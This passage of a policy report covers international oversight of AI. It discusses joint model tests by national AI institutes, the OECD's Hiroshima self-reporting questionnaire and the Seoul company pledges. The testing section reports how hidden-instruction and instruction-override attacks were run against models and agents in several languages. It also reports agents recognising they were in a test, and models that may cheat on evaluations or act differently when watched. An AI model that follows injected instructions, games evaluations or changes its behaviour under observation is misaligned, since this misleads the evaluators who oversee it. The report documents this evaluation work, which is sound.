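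Komaitis prefers a distributed network and bases his case on the computer security teams that learned to share warnings without a world authority. In a network, a dispute in one country need not stop the other members' work, and confidential evidence stays with national bodies that already have legal duties to protect it. But his concession about concentration implies that adding members does not help if none of them can obtain the developer's evidence.

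A central body would not automatically obtain evidence either. Its rights would come from a treaty that the United States or China could refuse to join, and a member with a veto could stop it from investigating. Supporters of the Call therefore have to show why states that refuse to share evidence with each other would share it with a new institution. One plausible answer is that a state may trust neutral staff with a defined mandate more than a rival's intelligence service. That trust depends on rules and technical safeguards that governments have not yet agreed on.

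In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Klein and Patrick (2024) argue that a "regime complex", a group of partly overlapping institutions with different functions, is more realistic than a single institution or network. AI raises problems of science, trade, security and development, and the same governments do not need to lead on all of them. The present arrangements already resemble a regime complex. The UN panel reviews the science, the OECD has an incident form, and the testing network works on methods.

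When forums overlap, a company or government can choose the one with the weakest rules, and a small country may not have enough diplomats to attend every meeting. Two bodies may also define an incident differently and send conflicting alerts. But overlap also reduces the damage when one forum fails. If the G20 cannot agree in Manchester, the testing network can continue its work, and if the UN reduces its panel's mandate, governments can still commission the International AI Safety Report.

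The choice differs for each function in the Call. Several bodies can share the work on standards if they use the same definitions. Verification needs legal access to the evidence, which only national authorities and the EU currently have. The case for a single office is strongest for convening states, because a government that receives an alarming test result needs to know whom to call and who will summon the others. This office could be small, with a secretariat, a secure channel and a list of contacts, and the UN or the testing network could host it. It would not need inspectors, but it would be of little use without a reporting duty.

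### What a coalition could monitor without the United States and China

A coalition that excludes the United States and China would miss the roughly 90% of large-scale AI computing power that the UN panel attributes to them, so it could not keep a nearly complete register of training runs. It could learn more about models than about data centres. Testers in Canada or Japan can buy access to most American models through the same interfaces as other customers. They can also download Chinese open-weight models and test these more thoroughly, without asking the Chinese government or the developer. The coalition could compare how the same models behave in different languages, publish the results and collect reports of harm within its borders. This would tell governments a good deal about models already in use, but little about models that a company keeps for its own staff or how well a developer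 follows its safety procedures.

The coalition would have to rely partly on the companies for that information. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI promised disclosure in Paris, even though their government did not sign the declaration. The coalition could ask them to send every member the same description of each model's dangerous capabilities, along with reports of serious incidents. Google, Meta and the leading Chinese developers have made no such promise under the declaration. The companies that signed would have a reason to disclose less if disclosure hurt their business.

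Access to markets gives governments firmer leverage. If a developer earns $50 billion a year and 30% of that comes from coalition countries, losing those sales would cost it $15 billion a year. That is ten times the EU's maximum fine of 3% of global turnover, which would be $1.5 billion. The EU can already restrict a model on its own market, and the other members could make similar information a condition of sale or of government contracts.

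Carrying out the threat would also hurt the governments that make it. Their hospitals and companies would lose a model they depend on, perhaps while competitors in other countries kept it. Washington might retaliate too. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American companies. Governments could defend demanding the same short incident report from every supplier more easily than a ban aimed at American firms, and they would be more likely to carry out a modest threat than one that would shut down their own services.

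Some members also have leverage over the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply important materials and equipment. Their governments could, in principle, make sales conditional on information about where the resulting chips go. But chips already in data centres would keep working, and the condition would affect new supplies only gradually. The United States also has influence over ASML, whose machines contain American technology, so the Dutch government would find it hard to sustain such pressure on American developers.

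Such a coalition could therefore monitor released models and incidents reasonably well, and use access to its markets as leverage to obtain some of the developers' own evidence. It could not check whether an American or Chinese company had declared all its training runs. If the US government let the Accord's auditors share their findings, the coalition could learn more about American companies' internal controls, but it would still need a separate arrangement with China.

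## Joint model tests by national AI institutes

A coalition that can test only released models needs testers in different countries to reach the same result. National AI institutes have worked on this since November 2024, when the United States founded what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are nine countries and the EU, and Britain is coordinating it in 2026. The members confirmed the new name and a new focus on measurement after meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

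Between November 2024 and July 2025, the member institutes ran three joint exercises, mainly to learn how to test models together. They repeatedly warned readers not to treat the scores as judgments of whether a model is safe. The most useful findings are therefore the cases where two competent teams got different results.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead countries | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (hacking) | Singapore (leaks and fraud), UK (hacking) |
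| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two in each strand, unnamed |
| Languages | 14, in one benchmark | 10 | 9 |
| Test items | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language; 40 hacking tasks and 13,000 hacking prompts | 156 tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks |
| Grading | Comparison with set answers | An AI grader, checked by native speakers | Two AI graders, checked by native speakers; hacking tasks had set answers |

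### November 2024: one model, three scores

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three benchmarks. These standard sets of questions, each with a scoring method, covered school mathematics, reading comprehension, and general knowledge in 14 languages. The teams knew that the first two were probably too easy to distinguish between the best models, but they wanted to see whether all three institutes would get the same scores.

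The three institutes' scores on the mathematics problems differed at first. The model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported. All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams had used the same examples. The teams shared their code, read each other's logs and found two causes. Their programs used different rules to pick the final answer out of the model's text, and they set different limits on how long the model could reason. After the teams fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. If Singapore used the benchmark's full set of 1,319 problems, that increase amounts to about 83 more correct answers.

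On the reading test, the American team scored Llama at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. The gap came from differences in how the teams prompted the model, not from a bug they could fix. The Americans asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The other two teams gave only basic instructions, Singapore with four worked examples and Britain with none. The American score is closer to what the model can do with skilled help, and the British score is closer to what a casual user would get. A law covering every model that scored above 80 would have applied to Llama under the American result but not the other two.

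Only the American team ran the multilingual benchmark. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had written all its worked examples in English, which may have lowered the model's scores in the other languages. The members therefore decided to involve native speakers in the next exercise.

### February 2025: ten languages and an unreliable grader

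In the second exercise, Singapore and Japan led a test of whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. The full set had 251 prompts designed to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, 148 about private information, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, which Singapore ran on Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model graded the responses as acceptable or unacceptable, and native speakers at the institutes then graded them again.

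The human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model received which score. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though within about 10 to 15 percentage points. The safeguards were weakest against attempts to override instructions. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

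The AI grader did much worse in some languages than in others. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of Japanese responses, 15% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. These disagreements arose most often when the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the grader rated the response safe because of the warning.

Japan's institute published figures comparing its AI grader with its staff. The staff judged 81 of one model's 400 responses unacceptable, and the AI grader flagged 41 of those. For the other model, it flagged 11 of the 30 that staff judged unacceptable. It never rejected a response that the staff had accepted. An institute that relied on the AI grader alone would have reported that about 10% of the first model's responses were unacceptable, compared with 20% under human grading. Human checking is slow, though. Two models, ten languages and 699 prompts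 produce nearly 14,000 responses, and at two minutes each, grading them all once would take about 470 hours.

Human graders also disagreed with each other. When a model accidentally repeated a password from the prompt, the grader of the Chinese responses counted the attack as successful and the grader of the English ones did not. Some graders changed their minds when they saw the same response again.

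Translation caused other problems. One prompt asked the model to translate the English word "Hello" into Spanish, but the Malay version spelled it "Helo", and the model refused because that isn't an English word. Shared prompts can also involve acts that are illegal in one country but lawful in another. Canada's team noted that prompts about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test for copyright infringement in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016.

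Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts on their own systems. In Japan's run, attempts to override instructions succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, so the model resisted about 36% of the Japanese attempts. In Singapore's run, at least one model gave acceptable responses to about 50% of the Japanese attempts. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Japan graded its run automatically and Japanese speakers graded Singapore's. Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference, because Singapore repeated its Japanese run and got consistent results.

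Britain led a separate strand on hacking. It gave Mistral Large the 40 tasks of the Cybench benchmark in English and Korean, ten times each, and ran 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark ten times each. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no success rates for these tests. It reports that the members applied a lesson from November by agreeing on the prompts in advance and all using Inspect, the British institute's testing software. This saved much of the time they would otherwise have spent reconciling results.

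### July 2025: agents

By the third exercise, the members had moved on to testing agents, which are models that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as email or a command line. They published the results when they met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States is not on the list of participants, although the testers used the American institute's version of Cybench.

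*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task in the strand on leaks and fraud. Some openly asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but the agent had to read a file or web page in which the testers had hidden a malicious instruction. In the rest, a careless agent might cause harm by accident, for example by posting a password along with some tweets. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data could move.

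The organisers had changed several things since February. They used two AI graders instead of one. They put the AI graders' verdicts on a separate sheet, because in February the human graders could see them while deciding. They also asked people to record more than a pass or fail, including whether the agent had invented facts and whether its actions matched its stated reasoning.

The larger of the two agents, a closed model, passed 46% of the tasks on average across the languages, and the smaller, open-weight one passed 23%. An agent could fail without doing any harm, because refusing a harmless request counted as a failure, as did being unable to use a tool in some of the tasks. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The pass rate therefore reflects both safety and competence, and France's institute advised looking at each kind of task separately.

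In Canada's tests, both agents were harder to hijack with hidden instructions in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team thought this was because the agents were worse at following the hidden Farsi instructions, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A government that tested only an early version could wrongly conclude that later versions would be just as hard to hijack.

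Some agents also noticed that they were in a test. When asked to invent personal details for a US social security application, one agent did so, then advised the user to handle such "simulations" responsibly. In the English tests, the testers counted at least two such cases for the larger model and five for the smaller one.

The AI graders were less reliable than in February. On average, one disagreed with human graders on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%, according to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. They were usually too lenient, though both were stricter than the human graders on Mandarin tasks. The institutes' chapters also differ slightly on the larger agent's English pass rate, which is 57.1% in Canada's and 60% in France's, perhaps because the two teams differed in how they treated tasks that nobody could assess.

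Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking strand. Two open-weight models attempted the 40 Cybench tasks and 79 easier ones from the Intercode benchmark. To solve a task, a model had to find a hidden string of text. The teams ran ten attempts at every task, then changed one setting at a time to see its effect.

The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on success rates. In one set of runs, the better model succeeded in 67.5% of Intercode attempts but only 10.5% of Cybench ones. Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text the model could process brought almost no extra successes. Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, did affect one of the models, but the reports conflict on which one. Seah and colleagues' detailed analysis finds that higher temperatures hurt Model E and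 barely affected Model F. Their list of key findings reverses the two models, and the AI Security Institute's summary repeats the reversal. The charts and statistics suggest that the detailed analysis is correct.

Chance also had a large effect on the results. On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. If a model succeeds in 20% of attempts at a dangerous task, a tester who tries once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail. With ten independent attempts, the chance of seeing only failures is about 11%.

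Other failures came from the test itself. A keyword search found signs of faults in the testing environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Such mistakes make a model look less capable than it is, which is more dangerous than overestimating it if the goal is to spot new abilities.

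The network does not appear to have published another joint exercise since July 2025, but Singapore and South Korea have continued testing together. *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* (Werner, 2026) reported in January that the two countries had tested whether agents leak data during ordinary office and customer service work. Across 12 realistic tasks, agents sometimes finished the job correctly but still mishandled the data, according to Singapore AISI, so a test that checked only whether the job was done would have missed these failures.

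### What the members have agreed

In February 2026 the members published eight points they had agreed on in San Diego, listed in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Several address problems from the exercises. For example, testers should state their purpose before they begin, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, report uncertainty, check transcripts for errors and consider other languages. These rules are sensible, but they would not help a government decide which of the three reading scores from November 2024 to use.

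The members left five questions open:

- whether testers should start from a theory of how a model could cause real harm
- what to test first when money and staff are short
- which results and methods to share, and which to keep confidential
- how flexible a standard report template should be
- how to test a whole product, including its tools and filters, as well as the model inside it

AISI reports that by July, three institutes had offered answers to some of these questions. Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, while withholding dangerous material such as chemical weapons questions. France's advised testers to decide first which decision a result would inform, and to start with light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. Singapore's described how to build realistic tests of complete products. Other members have not necessarily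 adopted these views.

In July 2026 the members completed more detailed guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, for third-party evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. It tells them to decide first why they are testing and then exactly what they want to measure. Next they should check construct validity, which means that a test measures what the tester believes it measures. Singapore's first mathematics score partly lacked construct validity because it depended in part on how well a program could find the answer in the model's text.

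Under the guidance on comparability, testers should always grade every model's answers in the same way. They may use different prompts and settings if the purpose is to find the most each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. Under this rule, the American team was entitled to refine its prompt in November 2024, but a fair comparison with another model would have required similar effort on that model.

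Eliciting a model's full capability carries the opposite risk, because a tester who keeps adjusting prompts until the score rises may end up with prompts that work only on those questions. The guidance therefore advises dividing the questions into three groups: a handful to explore with, 70–80% for adjusting the prompts, and 20–30% held back for the final run. With a benchmark of 200 questions, that could leave 50 for the final score. If the model gets 30 of them right, the score is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a tester with a small benchmark may need more questions to report a precise score.

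The advice on debugging covers some newer problems. Models may cheat, for example by searching for the answers online, or behave differently when they recognise a test. A company hosting a model may run a compressed or badly configured version of it. Testers should keep full logs, read transcripts of failures and odd results, and compare their first results with published scores. They can also use a second model to scan for cheating, as long as people check a sample of its findings.

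The guidance leaves out much of what governments most want to know. It does not cover:

- agents, although it says that many of its practices apply to them
- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- propensities, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- human uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do something, such as making a weapon
- assessment by specialists of whether a model can work at a professional level
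- open-world evaluations, an emerging field
- the design of new tests, and the interpretation of results

A model that could help a novice make a pathogen, or one that tends to deceive its developer, would raise questions mostly in these excluded areas. Leaving out interpretation is understandable in a technical document, but two institutes could follow the guidance exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents. They can draw on the July 2025 exercise, but the models tested then are now well over a year old.

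### What outside testers need, and what companies allow

Better methods help only if testers can get at the model. What they need depends on the question.

| Question | What testers need | Can they get it without the developer's help? |
|---|---|---|
| How does a released model behave for ordinary users? | The weights, or a customer account | Usually |
| What could the model do if somebody removed its safeguards? | A version without safeguards | Only if the weights are public |
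| Is an unreleased model dangerous? | Early access and enough time | No |
| Is the developer's own test result right? | The exact model version, prompts, settings and logs | Rarely |
| Is the model hiding an ability? | Its internal activity, as well as its answers | Only if the weights are public |

The joint exercises mostly used open-weight models, which avoided these difficulties. But open-weight models lag behind the leading closed models, so testers who rely on them always see older capabilities. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. This finding helps predict what attackers will soon be able to run on their own computers, but not what the newest closed models can do.

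Britain's institute has gone further by testing closed models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that it found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. But the institute has no legal power to demand a model, and they warn that its reliance on companies' goodwill is now a problem. In late September 2026, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would let the institute test its new models. It was Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

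In the same week, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discussed how to make results useful now that leading companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. A company can welcome outside evaluators in general and still choose which ones to admit. In November, both OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris declaration, which calls for developers to support independent evaluation only where appropriate. An evaluator chosen by the company may do excellent work, but other governments will want to know who set the questions, how long the tests lasted and whether the company could stop publication.

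The British government has not responded by seeking powers for its institute to compel developers. In October the AI Security Institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it did not want to impose requirements on developers and would instead help the industry develop standards. It also warned that risks were now appearing earlier, while developers are still building a model. Outside testers have the least access at that stage, and the institute will still need developers' permission to test.

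The EU is in a stronger position because the Commission can evaluate models under the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office belongs to the testing network, but a right to evaluate a model does not automatically include a right to share the findings with Canada or Japan. The members would need rules for handling confidential results before the EU's powers could help the others much.

### A technical arm for a future regime?

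The network has not yet done any regular monitoring. It ran three exercises in about nine months and has published none since. It mostly tested models anyone could download, and in the last two exercises it did not say which model got which score. Nobody checked whether developers had told the truth or kept their promises. The exercises were closer to a trial of the institutes' testing methods, done before anyone relies on the results.

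A monitoring regime would need that calibration. A developer might report that its new model succeeds at 30% of a set of hacking tasks, while an institute gets 45%. The November 2024 exercise suggests that this difference alone proves very little, since honest teams disagreed by more than nine points on a reading test. The institute would have to obtain the developer's prompts, settings and logs and repeat the run. If it still got 45% over enough attempts to rule out chance, the developer would have to correct its figure. Few other bodies have staff in ten jurisdictions who have practised this kind of comparison together.

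There is also a political argument for using the network, because the United States founded it, belongs to it and hosted the San Diego meeting, although it rejects international oversight of AI. Members can compare results without giving up any legal authority. In 2024, the Atlantic Council argued that national institutes could share expertise, datasets and infrastructure as well as findings. If a new institution or the UN needed test results, it could ask two or three institutes to examine the same model. This would be cheaper than building its own laboratory and harder for a single government to influence.

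But the network may keep its political support only if it stays technical. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that American participation should "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The United States might leave if the network began to police American companies. China, which is not a member, would have good reason to doubt that the network could judge Chinese models impartially. Inviting Chinese testers to repeat some of the work on open-weight models would be a modest way to address that doubt, but NIST's statement makes an invitation unlikely.

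The institutes' dependence on developers is a more immediate weakness. An institute that publishes an embarrassing result may not receive the developer's next model, so it has a reason to be tactful. No public evidence shows that any member has softened a finding for this reason, but outsiders could not easily tell if one had. Publishing scores without naming the models makes the problem worse. Anonymity was reasonable in exercises about method, but a government cannot act on a warning about an unnamed model.

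The network is also slow compared with the companies whose models it studies. Its first full guidance came 20 months after its founding and covers mainly question-and-answer tests, while companies are selling agents that work for hours on their own. Testing methods may always lag somewhat behind the models. A monitoring regime would never start if it waited for settled methods, so it would have to accept results with wide margins of error and repeat the tests as the methods improved.

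On balance, the network is well suited to producing evidence but not to deciding what should follow from it. If the same staff both tested models and recommended penalties, companies would have even less reason to give them access. A political body could set the thresholds and receive the results, while the institutes only took measurements and explained how sure they were of them.

The member institutes have yet to show that they can jointly test an important model. Two institutes could do so by separately testing the same closed model before its release, with enough attempts to give a useful margin of error, and publishing both results with the model named. The EU may be able to require access for its own AI Office, but the second institute would probably still need the developer's permission.

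## Company self-reporting under the G7 Hiroshima process

Outside testers can measure a model if its developer lets them, but tests do not show how the company decides whether to release it or who can stop a release. Governments depend mostly on companies' own written accounts for this information. The OECD collects these accounts under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in May 2023 during Japan's presidency. The OECD (2026) calls this the only global framework of its kind.

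### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

By the end of 2023, the G7 had adopted a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Its 11 actions include identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly, labelling AI-generated content and helping to write technical standards. The code included no way to check whether organisations followed it. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, G7 ministers promised to monitor the code's use in the Trento Declaration of March 2024, then asked the OECD to work out how.

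In February 2025, the OECD launched a questionnaire called the *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. It contains 39 questions, nearly all with free-text answers.

| Section | Questions | Example of what companies must describe |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How they test a model before it leaves development |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How they protect unreleased model weights |
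| Transparency reporting | 5 | Which test results they publish |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | How they share information about incidents |
| Content authentication | 2 | How users can recognise AI-generated content |
| Safety research and investment | 4 | What research they fund |
| Human and global interests | 4 | How they support education in AI |

The questions are about an organisation's practices, so a company files one report, not one for each model. Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI may take part if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that follows the OECD's AI principles. That seems to exclude Chinese developers. The company declares that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD publishes them in full on its website.

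### The 2024 pilot

The OECD first tried a draft on volunteers, from 19 July to 6 September 2024. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part, including large technology companies, start-ups, universities and consulting firms that audit AI. They praised the draft's broad coverage and its close fit with the code. The OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) also counts their complaints:

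- Fourteen wanted repetitive questions merged.
- Thirteen wanted more flexible formatting, such as bullet points and links.
- Twelve wanted clearer instructions, including word limits and examples.
- Nine wanted explanations of terms such as "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents".
- Six wanted a closer match with other voluntary schemes.
- Six wanted to know who would see their answers, and four of them worried about commercial secrets.

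The final form met some of these requests. It groups the code's 11 actions under seven themes, which may have removed some repetition, and companies can use bullet points and links. They also know that everything they submit will be public. But the form still includes a question about "unreasonable risks" without defining the term, and it has no word limit. Two neighbouring questions both cover how a company shares information about incidents. After the first round, participants were still asking for a glossary, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*.

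The pilot was a quick and useful trial of a questionnaire, but it hardly tested monitoring. The G7 members kept the answers confidential to encourage candour, so officials, customers and researchers outside the process could not try to use them. The OECD does not describe any attempt to check whether the answers were true. The feedback came from organisations that had filled in the form, which had good reason to care more about how long it took than about how much a sceptical reader could learn from their answers.

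### Two rounds of reports

The OECD's public list shows 25 reports from 2025 and another 35 from 2026, up to the end of November.

| | 2025 | 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 25 | 35 |
| Countries | Japan 9, US 7, Canada 2, Germany 2, five others with one each | France 10, Japan 8, US 7, Canada 4, South Korea 2, four others with one each |
| Large US developers | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and apparently Google |
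| Not on the list | Meta, xAI, Mistral AI, all Chinese developers | The same, and Amazon |

The growth came from organisations that had not reported before. Of the 25 that reported in 2025, 16 did so again in 2026. No French organisations reported in 2025, but they filed more reports than those of any other country in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of a revised form. The OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use that form, but only about 20 of them had a report on the list by the end of November. Amazon and Mistral AI had pledged but not reported, while Anthropic had reported but was not named among the pledgers.

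Many participants are far from the frontier of AI development, including the Paris transport operator RATP and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The school's 2025 report was 14 pages long. A table in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic's at 10 pages, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60. Length is weak evidence of quality, but a form that suits both a school and a frontier developer cannot include many questions about how frontier models are trained.

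The OECD's own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* by Perset and Fialho Esposito, compared the first 20 reports with the code. According to the OECD's summary, larger technology firms tended to concentrate on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced tests. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had gone beyond trials of watermarks and similar tools. Several participants found that writing the report had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive staff.

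This last effect may be the best evidence of a benefit so far, though it also rests on participants' own accounts. The other findings are lists of what participants claim to do. If 15 companies write that they test their models with simulated attacks, a reader learns that the practice is respectable, and perhaps common, but not how many of the tests were good.

### One question, two answers

The opening question asks how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks. OpenAI and Anthropic answered it on the same day in April 2025.

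In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI says it scores its models' capabilities in several risk categories. A model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them before further development. OpenAI also sorts risks by likelihood and impact into those it accepts, those it must reduce and those it will not tolerate. The report lists eight areas of concern, from help with chemical attacks to biased outputs.

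Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the question with one sentence directing the reader to a section of the company's Transparency Hub. Most of its other answers do the same.

OpenAI's answer describes two thresholds and what is supposed to happen at each. This is useful because anyone can later ask whether OpenAI followed its own rule for a particular model. But the answer does not explain what a model must be able to do to count as "High", who decides, or whether the rule has ever delayed a release. Some of this is in OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework.

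The hub Anthropic refers to may contain more than OpenAI's whole report, even though Anthropic's answer is short. But Anthropic can edit the hub at any time, and the OECD's published report only directs readers to it. Anyone checking in 2027 whether Anthropic has weakened its definition of risk since 2025 would need an archived copy of the hub.

Two full answers can also be hard to compare. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) names three high-risk capabilities that the company tracks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. Like OpenAI, it uses the ratings "high" and "critical", but neither company's answer gives a test score or a task that would earn a model either rating.

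All three companies answered "yes" when asked whether they use incident reports to help identify risks. Their answers are directly comparable but provide almost no information.

### Why comparison is difficult

Bogen and colleagues studied 24 of the 2025 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They found that 13 organisations described company-wide policies, 10 mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about models. Some wrote as developers and others as users of somebody else's AI. A third of the reports relied heavily on links, and about a third referred back to their own earlier answers, probably because the form is repetitive.

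Most organisations did not separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores. These gaps are partly due to the questions, many of which are about whether a company does something rather than exactly what it does. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that some companies under intense public scrutiny gave less detail than others and relied on documents they had already published, even though they had plenty of staff to write detailed answers.

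The 2026 form addresses some of this. The OECD tested it in a second pilot with organisations from seven countries, and it now directs model developers, application developers and deployers to the questions most relevant to each. It also covers AI agents. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that several questions combine tick-boxes with written answers so that readers can count how many organisations report a practice. However, a company with a thorough testing programme and one with a poor programme can both tick "yes". Microsoft has said that it contributed to the task force behind the new form, according to IT Brief UK. Its experience was surely useful, but a company that helps to write the questions may favour ones that are easy for it to answer.

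### What checking would require

The OECD's staff check that an organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* makes clear that they do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving inaccurate information or for acting in a way that does not match its report. But it assigns nobody to look for such cases, and removal is the only penalty.

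To verify OpenAI's rule that a "High" model needs safeguards before release, a reviewer would have to choose a model and obtain its dated scorecard, the test logs behind the score, a description of the safeguards, and the record of who approved the release and when. The reviewer would then compare the dates, have independent testers repeat some of the tests, and interview staff about any exception. Nearly all of this evidence is confidential, and the OECD cannot demand it.

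Some checks would require fewer resources. The OECD could save a dated copy of every page a company links to. It already reserves the right to request non-public supporting material and extra reports between yearly deadlines, so it could ask a company for an update after a serious incident. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who did the audit, when, and what they found. The White House Accord's auditors could supply this information if the companies allowed it.

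Regular updates matter too, because a true answer can become outdated. In its April 2025 report, OpenAI cited its testing work with the British institute. It has since reportedly refused the institute access to new models, so a government still relying on that report in late 2026 would have had the wrong impression. The OECD received 31 of the 2026 reports between June and September but gives all of them a publication date of 2 October, so some may have been four months old when the public first saw them.

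### Whether unverified reports are worth having

The system is cheap to run because OECD staff do not evaluate the reports, and it needs no treaty. In two years, 44 organisations from 11 countries have used it, including most of the leading American developers. Customers can use the reports to question a supplier, and smaller firms can copy good practice from them. Companies in different countries now describe their work under the same headings, which any stricter system would also need. Supporters add that ranking the reports would penalise candid companies, because one that admitted a weakness would score worse than one that stayed vague. Participants strongly oppose ranking for this reason.

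The argument that companies would report less honestly if the reports had consequences is sound, but it also means that governments should not base consequential decisions on the reports alone. Companies choose whether to report, what to include and how much detail to give. Meta and xAI have not reported and have faced no visible consequences. A ministry can reasonably use the reports as a source of questions for a developer, but not as evidence that the developer's models are safe.

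Domestic law could discourage false answers. California forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A false answer on the OECD's website might therefore break Californian law, though the OECD itself could only remove the company's name. This would deter lies more than omissions, since a company can avoid the legal risk by writing less.

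### The Seoul pledges

Companies made more specific promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. By March 2025, about 12 of the 20 had published a framework, and xAI's was only a draft. The published frameworks vary widely in detail, and none includes all the strongest commitments found across the group.

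About 60% is a poor result for a promise that required only a document. But outsiders could see who had missed the deadline, because the companies had promised a particular thing by a particular date. Outsiders can't check the answers to most of the OECD's questions this way, because the questions ask for descriptions rather than commitments. The Seoul pledges also drew in Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies, none of which has filed a report with the OECD. To find out whether a company would really hold back a model that crossed its own threshold, outsiders would need the same scorecards, logs and release records. The OECD could use deadlines too, by asking each developer to name a few things it will publish in the coming year, such as the test results for its next model, and then listing which of them appeared.

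## Certifying countries instead of companies

The OECD does not check what a developer writes in its report, but the developer's own government could, if it had a suitable law and enough staff. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would examine governments and leave them to oversee the companies. The IAIO would certify jurisdictions (territories with their own laws and regulators) that regulated frontier developers to an agreed standard. Certified countries would restrict trade with uncertified ones. International bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering already work in roughly this way, so governments can study how well the approach has worked there.

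### From standard to sanction

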